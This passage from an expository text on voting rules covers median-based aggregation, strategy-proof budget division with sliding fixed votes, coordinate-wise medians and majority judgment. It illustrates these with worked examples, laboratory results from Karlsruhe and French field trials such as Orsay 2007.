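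The group can handle absences by counting each missing member as a vote for last year's figure, which is 30 here. When the voters at 5 and 15 are away, the five votes are 25, 30, 30, 65 and 85, and the outcome is 30. The figure moves a given distance only if more than half of the full membership votes to move it at least that far, so the rule never takes it further from last year's figure than an honest vote with everybody present would.

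The drawback is a strong bias towards keeping the current figure. If 80 per cent of members vote, a change needs the support of more than 62 per cent of those voting. At 60 per cent turnout it needs more than 83 per cent, and at half or less no change is possible. In the student votes in Karlsruhe, where fewer than 30 per cent took part, this rule would have kept every budget as it was. It suits boards that nearly always meet in full, and ballots where a wrong change would do more harm than another year of the old figure.

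### Reports of what people believe

The median gives people a reason to report the outcome they want, but many groups use it to estimate something else, such as how good a performance was or what a repair will cost.

Suppose five judges score a gymnast out of 100, and one judge is the gymnast's friend. The other four report 60, 65, 72 and 80. The friend thinks the routine was worth 70. If she reports 70, the median is 70, and if she reports 100, it is 72. She wants the result to be 100, so she reports 100, as the theory predicts. The median limits her gain to two points, but she has no reason to report her honest score.

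*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) calls the median non-manipulable because no member can move the group's judgment towards her own sincere judgment by reporting something else. This definition fits an expert who wants the group to agree with her, but not the friend, who sincerely thinks 70 and moves the result from 70 to 72, away from her own judgment. The banks that reported for Libor were in the same position as the friend.

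Dietrich and List prove that if members report their beliefs, the median is more likely to be exactly right as the group grows. The result holds when members judge independently and each has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. Suppose each member is exactly right 20 per cent of the time, too high 40 per cent and too low 40 per cent. The median of 11 reports is then exactly right about 51 per cent of the time, and the median of 101 reports about 96 per cent.

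Now suppose that 15 of the 101 judges always report too high because they want a high result. The median is then exactly right only about 60 per cent of the time, because enough of the other 86 judges often make honest overestimates to push it above the truth. The median can also be wrong when all the judges rely on the same evidence, since that evidence sometimes misleads them together. Dietrich and List show that a larger panel is then still more likely to be right, but never certain to be.

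If a panel knows that some members lean in one direction, it can correct for this by choosing a report below or above the median. If 15 of 101 judges always report too high, the middle of the 86 honest reports is the 43rd or 44th report from the bottom. Dietrich and List cite a result that such rules can beat the median when judgments are biased. But the organiser has to know how many members lean and which way, and if she knows who they are, it is simpler to leave them off the panel.

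The wording of the question can also help. If a committee asks "What will the roof cost?" and its members disagree about repairing it, those in favour will give low figures and those against will give high ones. It is better to get the estimate from people with no stake, and then let the members vote on what to spend. Voters who grade candidates for an office nearly always care which one wins, so they have a stake in the result, as the gymnast's friend does.

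## Set several numbers at once, such as the parts of a budget

A council with a fixed budget has to divide it among schools, roads and parks. Each member reports a list of amounts that adds up to the total, and the rule has to return a list that does too. The average list always adds up, because if every member's list sums to 100, so does their average. The medians of the separate items may not add up to the total, and each way of correcting this has a drawback.

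### Medians that don't add up

Suppose three members divide 100 units among three projects, and each wants to split the money equally between a different pair. Their reports are (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). Every project has a median of 50, so the medians add up to 150, which is over budget. The medians can also add up to less than the budget. If each member wants to spend everything on a different project, all three medians are 0.

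This problem doesn't arise with two projects, because a member who reports 30 for one must report 70 for the other. With an odd number of members, the same person gives the middle report for both, so the group is in effect voting on one number.

With three projects, the group could go through them in a fixed order, giving the first two their medians and the third whatever remains. In the first example, the first two projects would get 50 each and the third would get nothing, although all three have the same support.

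### Scaling the medians to fit

A more even-handed fix multiplies every median by the same factor so that they add up to the budget. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) use an example with five voters to show why this scaled median isn't strategy-proof.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
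| Voter 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 100 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 100 |
| Voter 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Voter 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Medians, everyone honest | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Outcome after scaling by 100/80 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Medians if voter 1 reports (35, 35, 30) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Outcome after scaling by 100/50 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Voter 1 wants 60 for project C, and honest reports give it 75. Her own report is the median for C, so she can lower that median to 30. The medians then add up to 50, so scaling doubles them and she gets exactly her peak. Her figures for A and B don't matter as long as each is at least 10. None of the other voters can gain by switching from an honest report in response, so her lie is part of an equilibrium.

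She gains even if she doesn't get the number exactly right. If we measure her loss by adding up the differences on each project, reporting honestly gives an outcome 7.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 30 away from her peak. Reporting (30, 30, 40) gives (16.7, 16.7, 66.7), which is about 13 away.

Honest reports form an equilibrium when the same voter's report is the median for every project, because the medians then add up to the budget without scaling. This is plausible in a group whose members differ mainly in one respect, but not in a group where each project has its own supporters.

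### Fixed votes that slide

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to make the medians add up without rewarding lies. They use fixed votes, as in the strategy-proof rules for one number, but let them move. The literature calls these rules moving phantoms. With n voters, they work as follows:

1. Place n + 1 fixed votes on every project, all at 0. They outnumber the real reports, so every median is 0.
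2. Slide the fixed votes upwards, in the same way on every project. The medians can only rise.
3. Stop when the medians add up to the budget. These medians are the outcome.

The fixed votes can slide in many ways, and each way gives a different rule. In the rule Freeman and colleagues call independent markets, the fixed votes stay evenly spaced as they rise. If the spacing is s, they are at 0, s, 2s and so on up to ns, and any that reach the whole budget stop there.

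Suppose three voters have peaks of (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10).

| Spacing | Fixed votes on each project | Median A | Median B | Median C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 33.3 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 133.3 |

With a spacing of 20, for example, the seven figures for project A are, in order, 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and the middle one is 40. The medians now add up to 100, so the outcome is (40, 40, 20). The average of the honest reports would have been (46.7, 33.3, 20).

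Freeman and colleagues also describe the same outcome as the only equilibrium outcome of a game, which gives a quick way to check it. Each voter may spend up to one credit on each project, and the projects share the budget in proportion to the credits they receive. At (40, 40, 20), two voters think A has too little, two think B has too little and one thinks C has too little. They spend 2, 2 and 1 credits on A, B and C, which is 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the total.

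For the five voters in the earlier table, the fixed votes stop when they are 20 apart, and the outcome is (20, 20, 60). Voter 1 gets her peak by reporting it, whereas under the scaled median she had to lie to get it.

### Why a lie doesn't pay

Freeman and colleagues show that a voter can't gain by lying to shift the fixed votes, even though reports affect them. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps.

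First suppose the fixed votes stay where they were when she was honest. Each project then has an ordinary median with fixed votes, so her lie can only leave a project's figure unchanged or move it further from her peak. Let H be the total of these changes.

The medians may no longer add up to the budget, so the fixed votes move up or down until the medians do. This can help her on some projects, but the total movement equals the gap her lie created, which is at most H. She can therefore regain at most what she lost in the first step.

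The voter who wants (0, 50, 50) gets (40, 40, 20) if she reports honestly, which is 80 away from her peak. If she reports (0, 0, 100) and the fixed votes don't move, B falls to 20, so the outcome is 100 away and the medians add up to only 80. The fixed votes then rise until the medians add up to 100. If all 20 of the added units went to B and C, where she wants more, the outcome would be 80 away again. But 10 of them go to A, where she wants nothing, so the outcome is (50, 25, 25), which is still 100 away.

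The second step assumes that voters care equally about every misplaced pound, so that getting one project a pound closer to a voter's peak makes up for getting another a pound further away. Suppose two voters have peaks of (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20). Independent markets gives (60, 20, 20). If the first voter reports (82, 18, 0), the outcome is (62, 18, 20). The total difference from her peak is 40 either way, so under the proof's assumption she has no reason to lie. If she cares even slightly more about A than about B, she gains by lying.

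Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, give another reason to doubt that voters judge a budget by adding up its differences from their ideal. If someone thinks two large districts should get 40 per cent each and two small ones 10 per cent each, the differences add up to 20 points for both (50, 30, 10, 10) and (40, 40, 20, 0). Most people would think the second worse, because it leaves one district with nothing. A group can reduce this problem by guaranteeing each project a minimum and voting only on the rest.

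### Proportional or efficient, but not both

The independent markets rule is proportional, like the median with evenly spaced fixed votes. If ten voters each want the whole budget to go to one project, and six choose the first project, three the second and one the third, the projects get 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the money.

Another sliding rule moves the fixed votes to the top one at a time. It minimizes the total difference from the voters' peaks but, like the plain median, can give the whole budget to the project that a bare majority wants.

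Independent markets can pick one outcome when another would be better for every voter. In the last example, both voters want 80 for project A, but the rule gives it 60. Both would prefer (80, 10, 10), which is 20 away from each voter's peak instead of 40. Among the sliding rules, only the one that minimises the total difference always avoids this problem.

Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least three voters and three projects, no rule can be strategy-proof, proportional and efficient all at once. A rule is efficient if it never picks an outcome when another would be better for some voter and worse for none. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo divide £60,000 among parks, roads and schools. Ada wants half spent on parks and half on roads, Ben wants everything spent on roads, and Cleo wants half spent on roads and half on schools.

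Earlier steps of the proof settle two neighbouring cases. If Cleo asked for everything on schools, a rule with all three properties would have to give £10,000 to parks, £30,000 to roads and £20,000 to schools. If instead Ada asked for everything on parks, it would have to give £20,000 to parks, £30,000 to roads and £10,000 to schools. This outcome is £20,000 away from Ada's peak, so her honest report must lead to an outcome at least as close. Ada wants nothing for schools, so each pound spent there counts twice towards the distance, once as extra spending on schools and once as a pound missing elsewhere. Schools can therefore get at most £10,000. By the same reasoning, Cleo's honest report means schools must get at least £20,000, and no outcome can meet both conditions.

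The conflict disappears if each voter's satisfaction is the smallest fraction that any project receives of the amount she wanted for it. The rule that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction is then strategy-proof, proportional and efficient, and even groups of voters can't gain by misreporting together. In the two-voter example it chooses (66.7, 16.7, 16.7), which gives both voters five-sixths of what they wanted on every project they care about. Under independent markets, each gets only three-quarters of what she wanted for A.

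This is a strong assumption too, because it implies that a voter who wants £1 for a project finds every budget that omits the project equally worthless. No rule suits every kind of voter, so the group has to judge which description fits its members better.

### How far the outcome can stray from the average

The average of voters' honest reports is a natural standard of fairness, because it lets each of the n voters decide how to spend one nth of the money. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a strategy-proof rule may have to depart from that average. Suppose half the voters want to split the budget equally among m projects, and the other half want to give everything to the first project. Any strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike, treats projects alike and responds smoothly to reports must choose the equal split.

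With three projects, the first gets a third of the budget, whereas the honest average would give it two-thirds. With m projects, the shortfall is (m − 1)/(2m) of the budget, which is a quarter with two projects and 45 per cent with ten. It is slightly smaller when the number of voters is odd.

The average rule doesn't produce the average of what voters actually want either, because they exaggerate. With three projects, voters who want an equal split would report zero for the first project, and it would get half the budget. That is still closer to the true average of two-thirds than the strategy-proof outcome is.

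With m projects and n voters, a sliding rule called Ladder guarantees that no project's share differs from the average of the honest votes by more than (m − 1)/(2m) of the budget, and no better guarantee of this kind is possible. Ladder's fixed votes all rise at the same speed, but each starts only when the one ahead has climbed 1/n of the way. With three projects, Ladder also achieves the best possible limit on the total difference from the average. Nobody has yet shown which rule does so with more than three.

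De Berg and colleagues found the first convincing examples of rules outside the sliding family, which researchers had hoped might be fairer, but these examples don't help. One type runs a sliding rule, then cuts any project above a set threshold back to that threshold and shares the excess equally among the others. With a threshold of 60, a group that unanimously wants (100, 0, 0) gets (60, 20, 20). They also built a rule that respects unanimous wishes, but proved it strategy-proof only for two voters and three projects. The limits on distance from the average also apply to all these rules.

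### Choosing among the sliding rules

Many sliding rules are proportional, and *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compares them by how much of the budget goes where each voter wanted it. The paper's rule, UtilProp, moves the fixed votes one at a time, and each stops at its own point on an evenly spaced ladder. For the voters at (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10), it gives (45, 45, 10). This differs from the three peaks by a total of 200, compared with 220 under independent markets. The paper proves that no proportional sliding rule does better than UtilProp on this measure, for any set of reports. The Ladder rule also always does at least as well as independent markets.

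Even the best proportional rule can fall well short of the highest possible total. Suppose six voters are dividing a budget among four projects. Three want all the money to go to the first project, and the other three each want it all to go to a different one of the remaining projects. A proportional rule gives the first project half the budget and the others a sixth each. Each voter in the majority then gets 50 per cent of the budget spent as they wanted, and each of the others gets 16.7 per cent, for a total of 200. Giving everything to the first project would make the total 300. Cembrano and colleagues show that with m projects, the highest possible total can be up to (√m + 1)/2 times what UtilProp achieves, which is 1.5 times with four projects and twice with nine.

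This proportionality also protects minorities less than it seems to, because it applies only when every voter wants to spend everything on one project. Suppose one of two voters wants (100, 0, 0) and the other wants (0, 50, 50). Independent markets and UtilProp both give each project a third of the budget, so the first voter's project gets less than half even though she is half the group.

Cembrano and colleagues propose a stronger standard, which divides the budget into equal shares, one per voter, and lets each share go only to projects that get no more than that voter wanted for them. In this example, the first voter's half could go only to her project, which would get 50. They prove that no strategy-proof rule that treats projects alike can always meet this standard, so a group that wants this protection has to accept that some members may gain by lying.

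Some budgets come in whole units, such as hiring posts or hours in a timetable. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that independent markets, a sliding rule, becomes manipulable when its outcome is rounded in any of several standard ways. The paper's solution is to move the fixed votes in whole steps, one vote on one project at a time, so that the medians never rise by more than one unit at a time. The rule must set the order of the projects in advance, because two voters may want a single post for different departments and the post can't be split.

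This works only if voters also report whole numbers. If they may report fractions but the outcome must be whole, any strategy-proof rule under which every division can win lets one voter dictate the outcome. So a ballot on hiring posts should accept only whole numbers.

### What students did in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann compared the average with the scaled median in an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in October 2015. The 120 participants formed groups of five, and each group divided 100 units among three projects. Half the groups used the average and half the scaled median. Participants earned more the closer the outcome was to their assigned peak. They earned about 14 to 200 points a round, and 100 points were worth €1.

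Each group voted on three of four sets of peaks, one of which was the set in the table above. Participants voted on each set for five rounds knowing only their own peaks, and later for three rounds knowing everybody's. After each round they saw the outcome but not the individual votes. For each set, the predicted outcome was the same under both rules, so any difference in results between the rules would come from how people voted.

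| | Average | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Efficient outcomes, others' peaks hidden | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Efficient outcomes, others' peaks known | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Mean points per round, others' peaks hidden | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Mean points per round, others' peaks known | 34.2 | 43.4 |

Under the average, participants soon learned to exaggerate. When they didn't know the others' peaks, the share of honest votes fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. About 36 per cent of all votes matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49 per cent matched it or came close.

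For most participants, the equilibrium vote was to put all the money on the project they most wanted to fund. That vote was harder to find in one set of peaks. All five participants wanted to spend most on project C, but two of them wanted to give it 55 and the equilibrium gave it 60. Their best vote was to put everything on A or B, even though they wanted no more than 30 for either. Only 11 per cent of the votes in that set matched the equilibrium, although 28 per cent were the best reply to the previous round. Extra projects therefore make it harder to exaggerate effectively, but they don't make people vote honestly.

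In two of the four sets of peaks, one member of the group could get her peak under the scaled median by lying, if the others were honest. Nobody found the lie, even after seeing all the peaks. To find it, Voter 1 in the table would have had to notice that C kept getting more than she wanted and then ask for much less than 60.

This is somewhat reassuring for a group that wants a simple rule, but eight laboratory rounds are a weak test. A department head who divides the same budget with the same colleagues every year has more time to learn and more to gain.

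Few votes were honest under the scaled median either, but most of the lies were harmless. For about 60 per cent of votes, no other vote would have given the voter a better result if the rest of the group was honest. When participants knew all the peaks, those whose report was the median on every project, or who had a profitable lie available, voted honestly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the others.

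The scaled median gave higher earnings, but two features of the design may have helped it. In two of the four sets, one participant held the median on every project, so the medians needed no scaling when everyone was honest. The payments also rose steeply close to a participant's peak, which rewards a rule that often lands exactly on somebody's peak. Puppe and Rollmann warn that the result depends on the peaks they chose. They didn't test moving phantoms, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust and understand a rule with sliding fixed votes.

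### Numbers with no fixed total

Some groups set several numbers that don't have to add up to a fixed total, such as the east and north coordinates of a new clinic. They can take the median of each coordinate separately. With an odd number of voters, no one can bring either median closer to her peak by reporting falsely, so this *coordinate-wise median* is strategy-proof for anyone who always prefers each coordinate to be closer to her peak, whatever the other one is. Voters who want the shortest straight-line distance to the clinic meet this condition.

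The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. Voters can manipulate it, though it sounds like a better choice for a clinic. Suppose four villages are at (0, 3), (10, 3), (2, 1) and (8, 5) on a map marked in kilometres. The total distance to the first two is smallest anywhere on the line between them, and the same is true of the last two. The geometric median is therefore where the two lines cross, at (5, 3), which is 3.6 km from the village at (8, 5). If that village reports (14, 5) instead, the crossing point moves to (8, 3), only 2 km from its true location.

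A coordinate-wise median that always takes the lower of the two middle reports puts the clinic at (2, 3), and no village can gain by lying. The total distance from the four villages to the clinic is 18.3 km, compared with 17.2 km if the clinic were at the geometric median of honest reports.

The outcome also depends on the direction of the axes. With villages at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). If the group turns the axes by 45 degrees, the same method gives (5, 5) in the original coordinates. As with the ends of a scale, the group should fix the axes before anyone knows the proposals.

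*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, September 2026) proves that no strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and doesn't use chance has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median. This holds for three or more voters and any number of coordinates. The worst case is the largest possible ratio of the total distance under a rule to the smallest possible total. For the coordinate-wise median, this ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55.

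A rule that treats voters unequally can do better in a small group. With four voters and at least three coordinates, counting one voter's report twice lowers the worst case from at least 1.49 to 1.41. This advantage disappears as the group grows.

Unlike the median of one number, the coordinate-wise median doesn't resist groups of voters who misreport together. Suppose three voters set three numbers, have peaks of (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and judge outcomes by straight-line distance. If they report truthfully, all the medians are 0, and each voter is 10 away from her peak. If all three report (3.3, 3.3, 3.3) instead, each is only about 8.2 away.

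A rule that voters can manipulate may still be acceptable if manipulation does little harm. Bailey and Tovey measure this harm by the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the outcome when voters are strategic divided by its cost when they are honest, in the worst case. Both costs are measured against voters' true peaks. They count only equilibria in which no voter lies more than she needs to. Their more favourable results apply when each number has its own lower and upper limit and every combination within those limits is allowed.

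With an even number of voters, taking the midpoint between the two middle reports on each coordinate is manipulable, but its price of anarchy is 1. This means strategic voting may move the outcome, but it doesn't increase the total distance, measured by adding up the differences on each coordinate.

For the average, they measure loss by squared distance, and the ratio is between n and 2n for n voters. Suppose four voters want 0, a fifth wants 1, and the scale runs to 5. The fifth reports 5 and raises the average from 0.2 to 1. The total squared distance between the average and what each voter wants rises from 0.8 to 4, five times as much.

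The geometric median has no upper limit on its price of anarchy when the number of voters is even and at least four, and the rule breaks ties at the midpoint. Suppose three voters want (0, 0) and a fourth wants a point just above it, but two of them report (−1, 1) and the other two report (1, 1). Every point between those two reports has the same total distance to them, so the outcome is the midpoint, (0, 1). If one voter changes her report, two matching reports remain at the opposite corner, and the outcome jumps there, even further from where she wants it. Four people who nearly agree seem unlikely to vote this way, so the case shows only that the rule has no guarantee.

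These results don't carry over to budgets, because projects that share a total can't take every combination of values. The possible splits among three projects form a triangle, and Bailey and Tovey show that on some triangles the harm has no limit under either the average or the midpoint version of the coordinate-wise median.

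## Elect a candidate by median grade

An election picks one of several candidates, so there is no single amount for voters to report. A group can still use the median if every voter grades every candidate on the same scale. The candidate with the highest median grade wins. The best-known rule of this kind is *majority judgment*. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), Balinski and Laraki developed it from Galton's idea for juries and councils.

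### Grades and ties

Majority judgment uses words as grades, because Balinski and Laraki think numbers encourage voters to exaggerate. The ballot they tested in France had six grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject. The table numbers them from 5 down to 0 and shows how five council members might grade three candidates for chair.

| Candidate | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Eve | Median | Average |
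|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Lopez | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Moss | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Khan and Moss both have a median grade of 3. To break the tie, the rule removes one 3 from each and takes the median of the remaining grades, using the lower middle grade when the number of grades is even. Khan's remaining grades are 1, 1, 4 and 4, with a median of 1. Moss's are 2, 2, 3 and 5, with a median of 2, so Moss wins. If the medians had matched again, the rule would have removed one copy of that grade from each candidate and repeated the comparison. Two candidates stay tied only if they have exactly the same grades.

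With thousands of voters, a shortcut can break the tie. For each tied candidate, the rule calculates the share of voters who gave a grade above the median and the share who gave one below it. If the largest of all these shares is a share above the median, that candidate ranks ahead of the others, and if it is a share below, that candidate ranks behind them. This works because, as the middle grades are removed, the median changes first for the candidate with the largest share.

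If Moss withdraws, Khan still beats Lopez, because each median depends only on that candidate's own grades. But this assumes that voters don't change their grades when the list of candidates changes. Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, found signs that voters compare candidates under approval voting, where each voter ticks as many names as they like. In French experiments, people ticked an average of 3.15 of 16 candidates in 2002 and 2.33 of 12 in 2007, about a fifth of the list both times. Balinski and Laraki argue that grades with a familiar meaning, such as those French schools use, make voters judge each candidate separately.

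### What a voter can gain by exaggerating

Suppose Ben cares only that each candidate gets the grade he thinks they deserve. Each candidate's grade is then a separate vote on one number, so under the median rule he can't gain by exaggerating.

Most voters in an election also care who wins. With Moss out of the race, Khan beats Lopez by a median grade of 3 to 2, although Ada, Ben and Cleo all prefer Lopez. The table shows what each of these three voters could do alone.

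| Voter | Honest grades (Khan, Lopez) | Khan's median if the voter gives Khan 0 | Lopez's median if the voter gives Lopez 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1, 4 | 3 | 2 |

Ada can elect Lopez by giving Khan 0, and Ben can do it by giving Lopez 5. Cleo can't change either median.

Balinski and Laraki prove that a voter who prefers the losing candidate may be able to lower the winner's median or raise the loser's, but never both. To lower Khan's median, a voter must have given Khan at least 3. If she prefers Lopez, she gave Lopez more than 3, which is already above Lopez's median, so raising that grade has no effect. If she can instead raise Lopez's median, her grade for Khan is already below Khan's median, so lowering it has no effect.

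The guarantee holds for all three voters in the table, but Khan still loses, because moving one median is enough to change the winner. The guarantee also covers only the medians. In a small group, where the tie-break may depend on other grades, one ballot can sometimes help one candidate and hurt the other.

Ada doesn't need to know which of her two grades matters. With only two candidates, voters can never hurt the one they prefer by giving that candidate 5 and the other 0, so a voter who cares only about who wins may as well do both. This is riskier with a third candidate. Suppose Moss, Ben's favourite, is still running and about to win. If Ben gives Lopez 5 to make sure Khan loses, Lopez's median rises to 4 and Lopez beats Moss.

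### Adding up the grades instead

*Score voting*, also called range voting, elects the candidate with the highest total or average. Khan beats Lopez under this rule too, by 2.6 to 2.4. But now Cleo can also change the result. If she gives Khan 0 and Lopez 5, Lopez wins by 2.6 to 2.4.

When candidates are elected by average grade, nearly every voter who cares only about the result does best by giving only top and bottom grades, much as when a group averages reports of a single number. Under a median, only some of a voter's grades have any effect.

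One way to compare the rules is to add the number of voters who can raise a candidate's final grade to the number who can lower it. Under the median, three voters can raise Lopez's grade and three can lower it, and only Ben can do both. Under the average, four can raise it and four can lower it, because the voter already at 5 can't raise it and the voter already at 0 can't lower it. Balinski and Laraki show that with n voters this total can reach 2n under the average but never exceeds n + 1 under the median, and that no rule of this kind has a lower maximum.

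Independent simulations also suggest that score voting is easy to manipulate. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, tested eight rules, none of them a median rule. He used elections from three sources, including ratings that 21,474 survey respondents gave American politicians between 1968 and 2008. For each election, he checked whether some group of voters could all gain by misreporting together while everyone else stayed honest. Score voting and approval voting were among the four most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the one with the fewest first choices drops out in each round.

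### If everyone uses only the top and bottom grades

If Ada, Ben and Cleo each give Khan 0 and Lopez 5, and Dora and Eve do the reverse, Lopez's median is 5 and Khan's is 0. When everyone grades two candidates this way, electing the one with the higher median gives the same result as a majority vote.

If every voter gives only 0s and 5s, electing by median grade with several candidates becomes approval voting. A candidate's median is 5 if more than half the voters give 5, and 0 otherwise. If several candidates tie at 5 or at 0, the tie-break picks the one with the most 5s. Score voting would elect the same candidate, so the two rules differ only if some voters use the grades in between.

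The tie-break could then decide the election. In the French approval experiments, no candidate had majority support. The leaders were Lionel Jospin with 40.5 per cent in 2002 and François Bayrou with 49.7 per cent in 2007. If voters had expressed the same views using only the top and bottom grades, every candidate's median would have been Reject.

The tie-break is more awkward when most voters reject every candidate but the rest grade carefully, because it depends only on who has the fewest Rejects. A candidate with 40 per cent Poor and 60 per cent Reject would beat one with 30 per cent Excellent and 70 per cent Reject.

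This hasn't happened at the top of the field in the French trials. Balinski and Laraki report in *Judge* on a poll of 991 registered voters in April 2011, a year before a presidential election. Only Marine Le Pen had a median of Reject. She came second with 20.6 per cent when the same people named one candidate each, but last under majority judgment, because 55.6 per cent graded her Reject. The winner, Martine Aubry, had a median of Good.

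### The Orsay experiment

Balinski and Laraki held their largest trial with full ballots in Orsay, near Paris, during the first round of the presidential election on 22 April 2007. After casting their official votes, people in three of the town's twelve precincts could grade all twelve candidates on paper, in a booth. Of 2,360 voters, 1,752 took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid.

| Candidate | Official vote in the three precincts | Median grade | Share above the median | Share below the median |
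|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 25.5% | Good | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Royal | 29.9% | Good | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| Sarkozy | 29.0% | Good | 38.9% | 46.9% |
| Le Pen | 5.9% | Reject | 25.7% | none |

The three leaders had the same median grade, Good, so the tie-break decided their order. For each pair of candidates, it compares the shares of voters who graded each one above Good and below Good, and the largest of these four shares decides. Bayrou beat Royal because the largest share was the 44.3 per cent who graded him above Good. Sarkozy lost to Royal because the largest share was the 46.9 per cent who graded him below Good.

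Voters had little trouble with the ballot, and most took about a minute. A third gave their highest grade to more than one candidate, which the official ballot didn't allow. The grades implied that Royal would beat Sarkozy by 52.3 per cent to 47.7 in a run-off, close to the 51.3 per cent she won in these precincts two weeks later.

The vote wasn't binding, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Balinski and Laraki used the ballots to work out what might have happened if voters had exaggerated. About 33 per cent of voters graded Royal above Bayrou, but 9 per cent couldn't help her by exaggerating because they had already graded her above her median and Bayrou below his. In one scenario, a little over a third of the others exaggerated. Bayrou still won, but narrowly, with 42.2 per cent of his grades above Good to Royal's 42.0. Royal would have won if all the voters who could lower Bayrou's standing,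 about 16 per cent, had done so.

They also drew 10,000 random samples of ballots and counted how often the runner-up's supporters could make their candidate win. In the "strong preference" test, everyone who graded the runner-up at least two steps above the winner gave the runner-up the top grade and the winner the bottom grade. In the "30 per cent" test, 30 per cent of all those who preferred the runner-up did this. The samples came either from all the ballots or from 501 ballots that matched the national vote. The table shows the number of successes with samples of 101 ballots.

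| Rule | All ballots, strong preference | All ballots, 30 per cent | National match, strong preference | National match, 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the grades | 9,418 | 8,657 | 9,965 | 9,769 |
| One vote each | 8,435 | 6,372 | 8,699 | 4,411 |
| Approval (Very Good or better) | 3,559 | 3,966 | 8,407 | 8,557 |
| Head-to-head majorities | 5,071 | 1,702 | 7,042 | 4,641 |
| Majority judgment | 3,138 | 3,852 | 6,142 | 5,369 |

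Balinski and Laraki repeated the four tests with samples of 201 ballots. Majority judgment was the hardest rule to manipulate in four of the eight tests, and adding up the grades was the easiest in seven. Manipulation of majority judgment still succeeded between 26 and 75 per cent of the time. The winner's supporters never responded in these tests, which makes every rule look more vulnerable than it would be if both sides exaggerated.

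*On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a page on a website that campaigns for score voting, disputes that medians resist one-sided exaggeration. In its model, voters score two candidates at random from 0 to 1, and some of those who prefer one candidate exaggerate by giving that candidate 1 and the other 0. If a quarter of that side exaggerates, the other candidate's median and average fall from .50 by almost the same amount, to .464 and .458. If the whole side does, the median falls to 0 and the average only to .333. According to the page, the median is twice as resistant as the average in a more general version of the model, so the result depends heavily on who is assumed to exaggerate.

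### Votes that counted

Juries have used majority judgment more often than electorates have. In a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, 60 judges in juries of up to five tried it on 1,247 wines. Three of the five available grades made up 97 per cent of those given. With so few grades in use, ties between medians are common, and an adviser on the trial recommended a longer scale. In 2009 a jury at Harvard's Nieman Foundation used seven grades, from Absolutely Outstanding to Neutral, to choose among five nominees for a journalism award.

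The largest use so far was the Popular Primary of January 2022, an online vote to unite the French left behind one presidential candidate. About 390,000 people graded seven candidates on a five-point scale. Christiane Taubira won with a median of the second-highest grade. Anne Hidalgo, Yannick Jadot and Jean-Luc Mélenchon had refused to be bound by the vote and continued their campaigns. Taubira withdrew in March, short of the 500 signatures a candidate needs. The primary showed that a very large group can vote this way, but not how honestly people graded, because nobody knows what they really thought of the candidates they marked down.

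### How a candidate almost everyone prefers can lose

The score-voting page gives an example that it credits to Rob Lanphier in 1998. Ninety-nine voters score two candidates from 0 to 100.

| Voters | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 |

Candidate A's median grade is 50 and candidate B's is 51, so B wins, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. A would win by average grade, 74 to 26.

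A scale with fewer grades removes this case. If 49, 50, 51 and 52 all count as Good, the candidates tie, and A wins the tie-break because 49 voters grade A above Good and 49 grade B below it. But the problem can still occur with six grades. Suppose 49 voters give A Excellent and B Very Good, one gives A Acceptable and B Good, and 49 give A Acceptable and B Reject. B's median is Good and A's is Acceptable, so B wins again.

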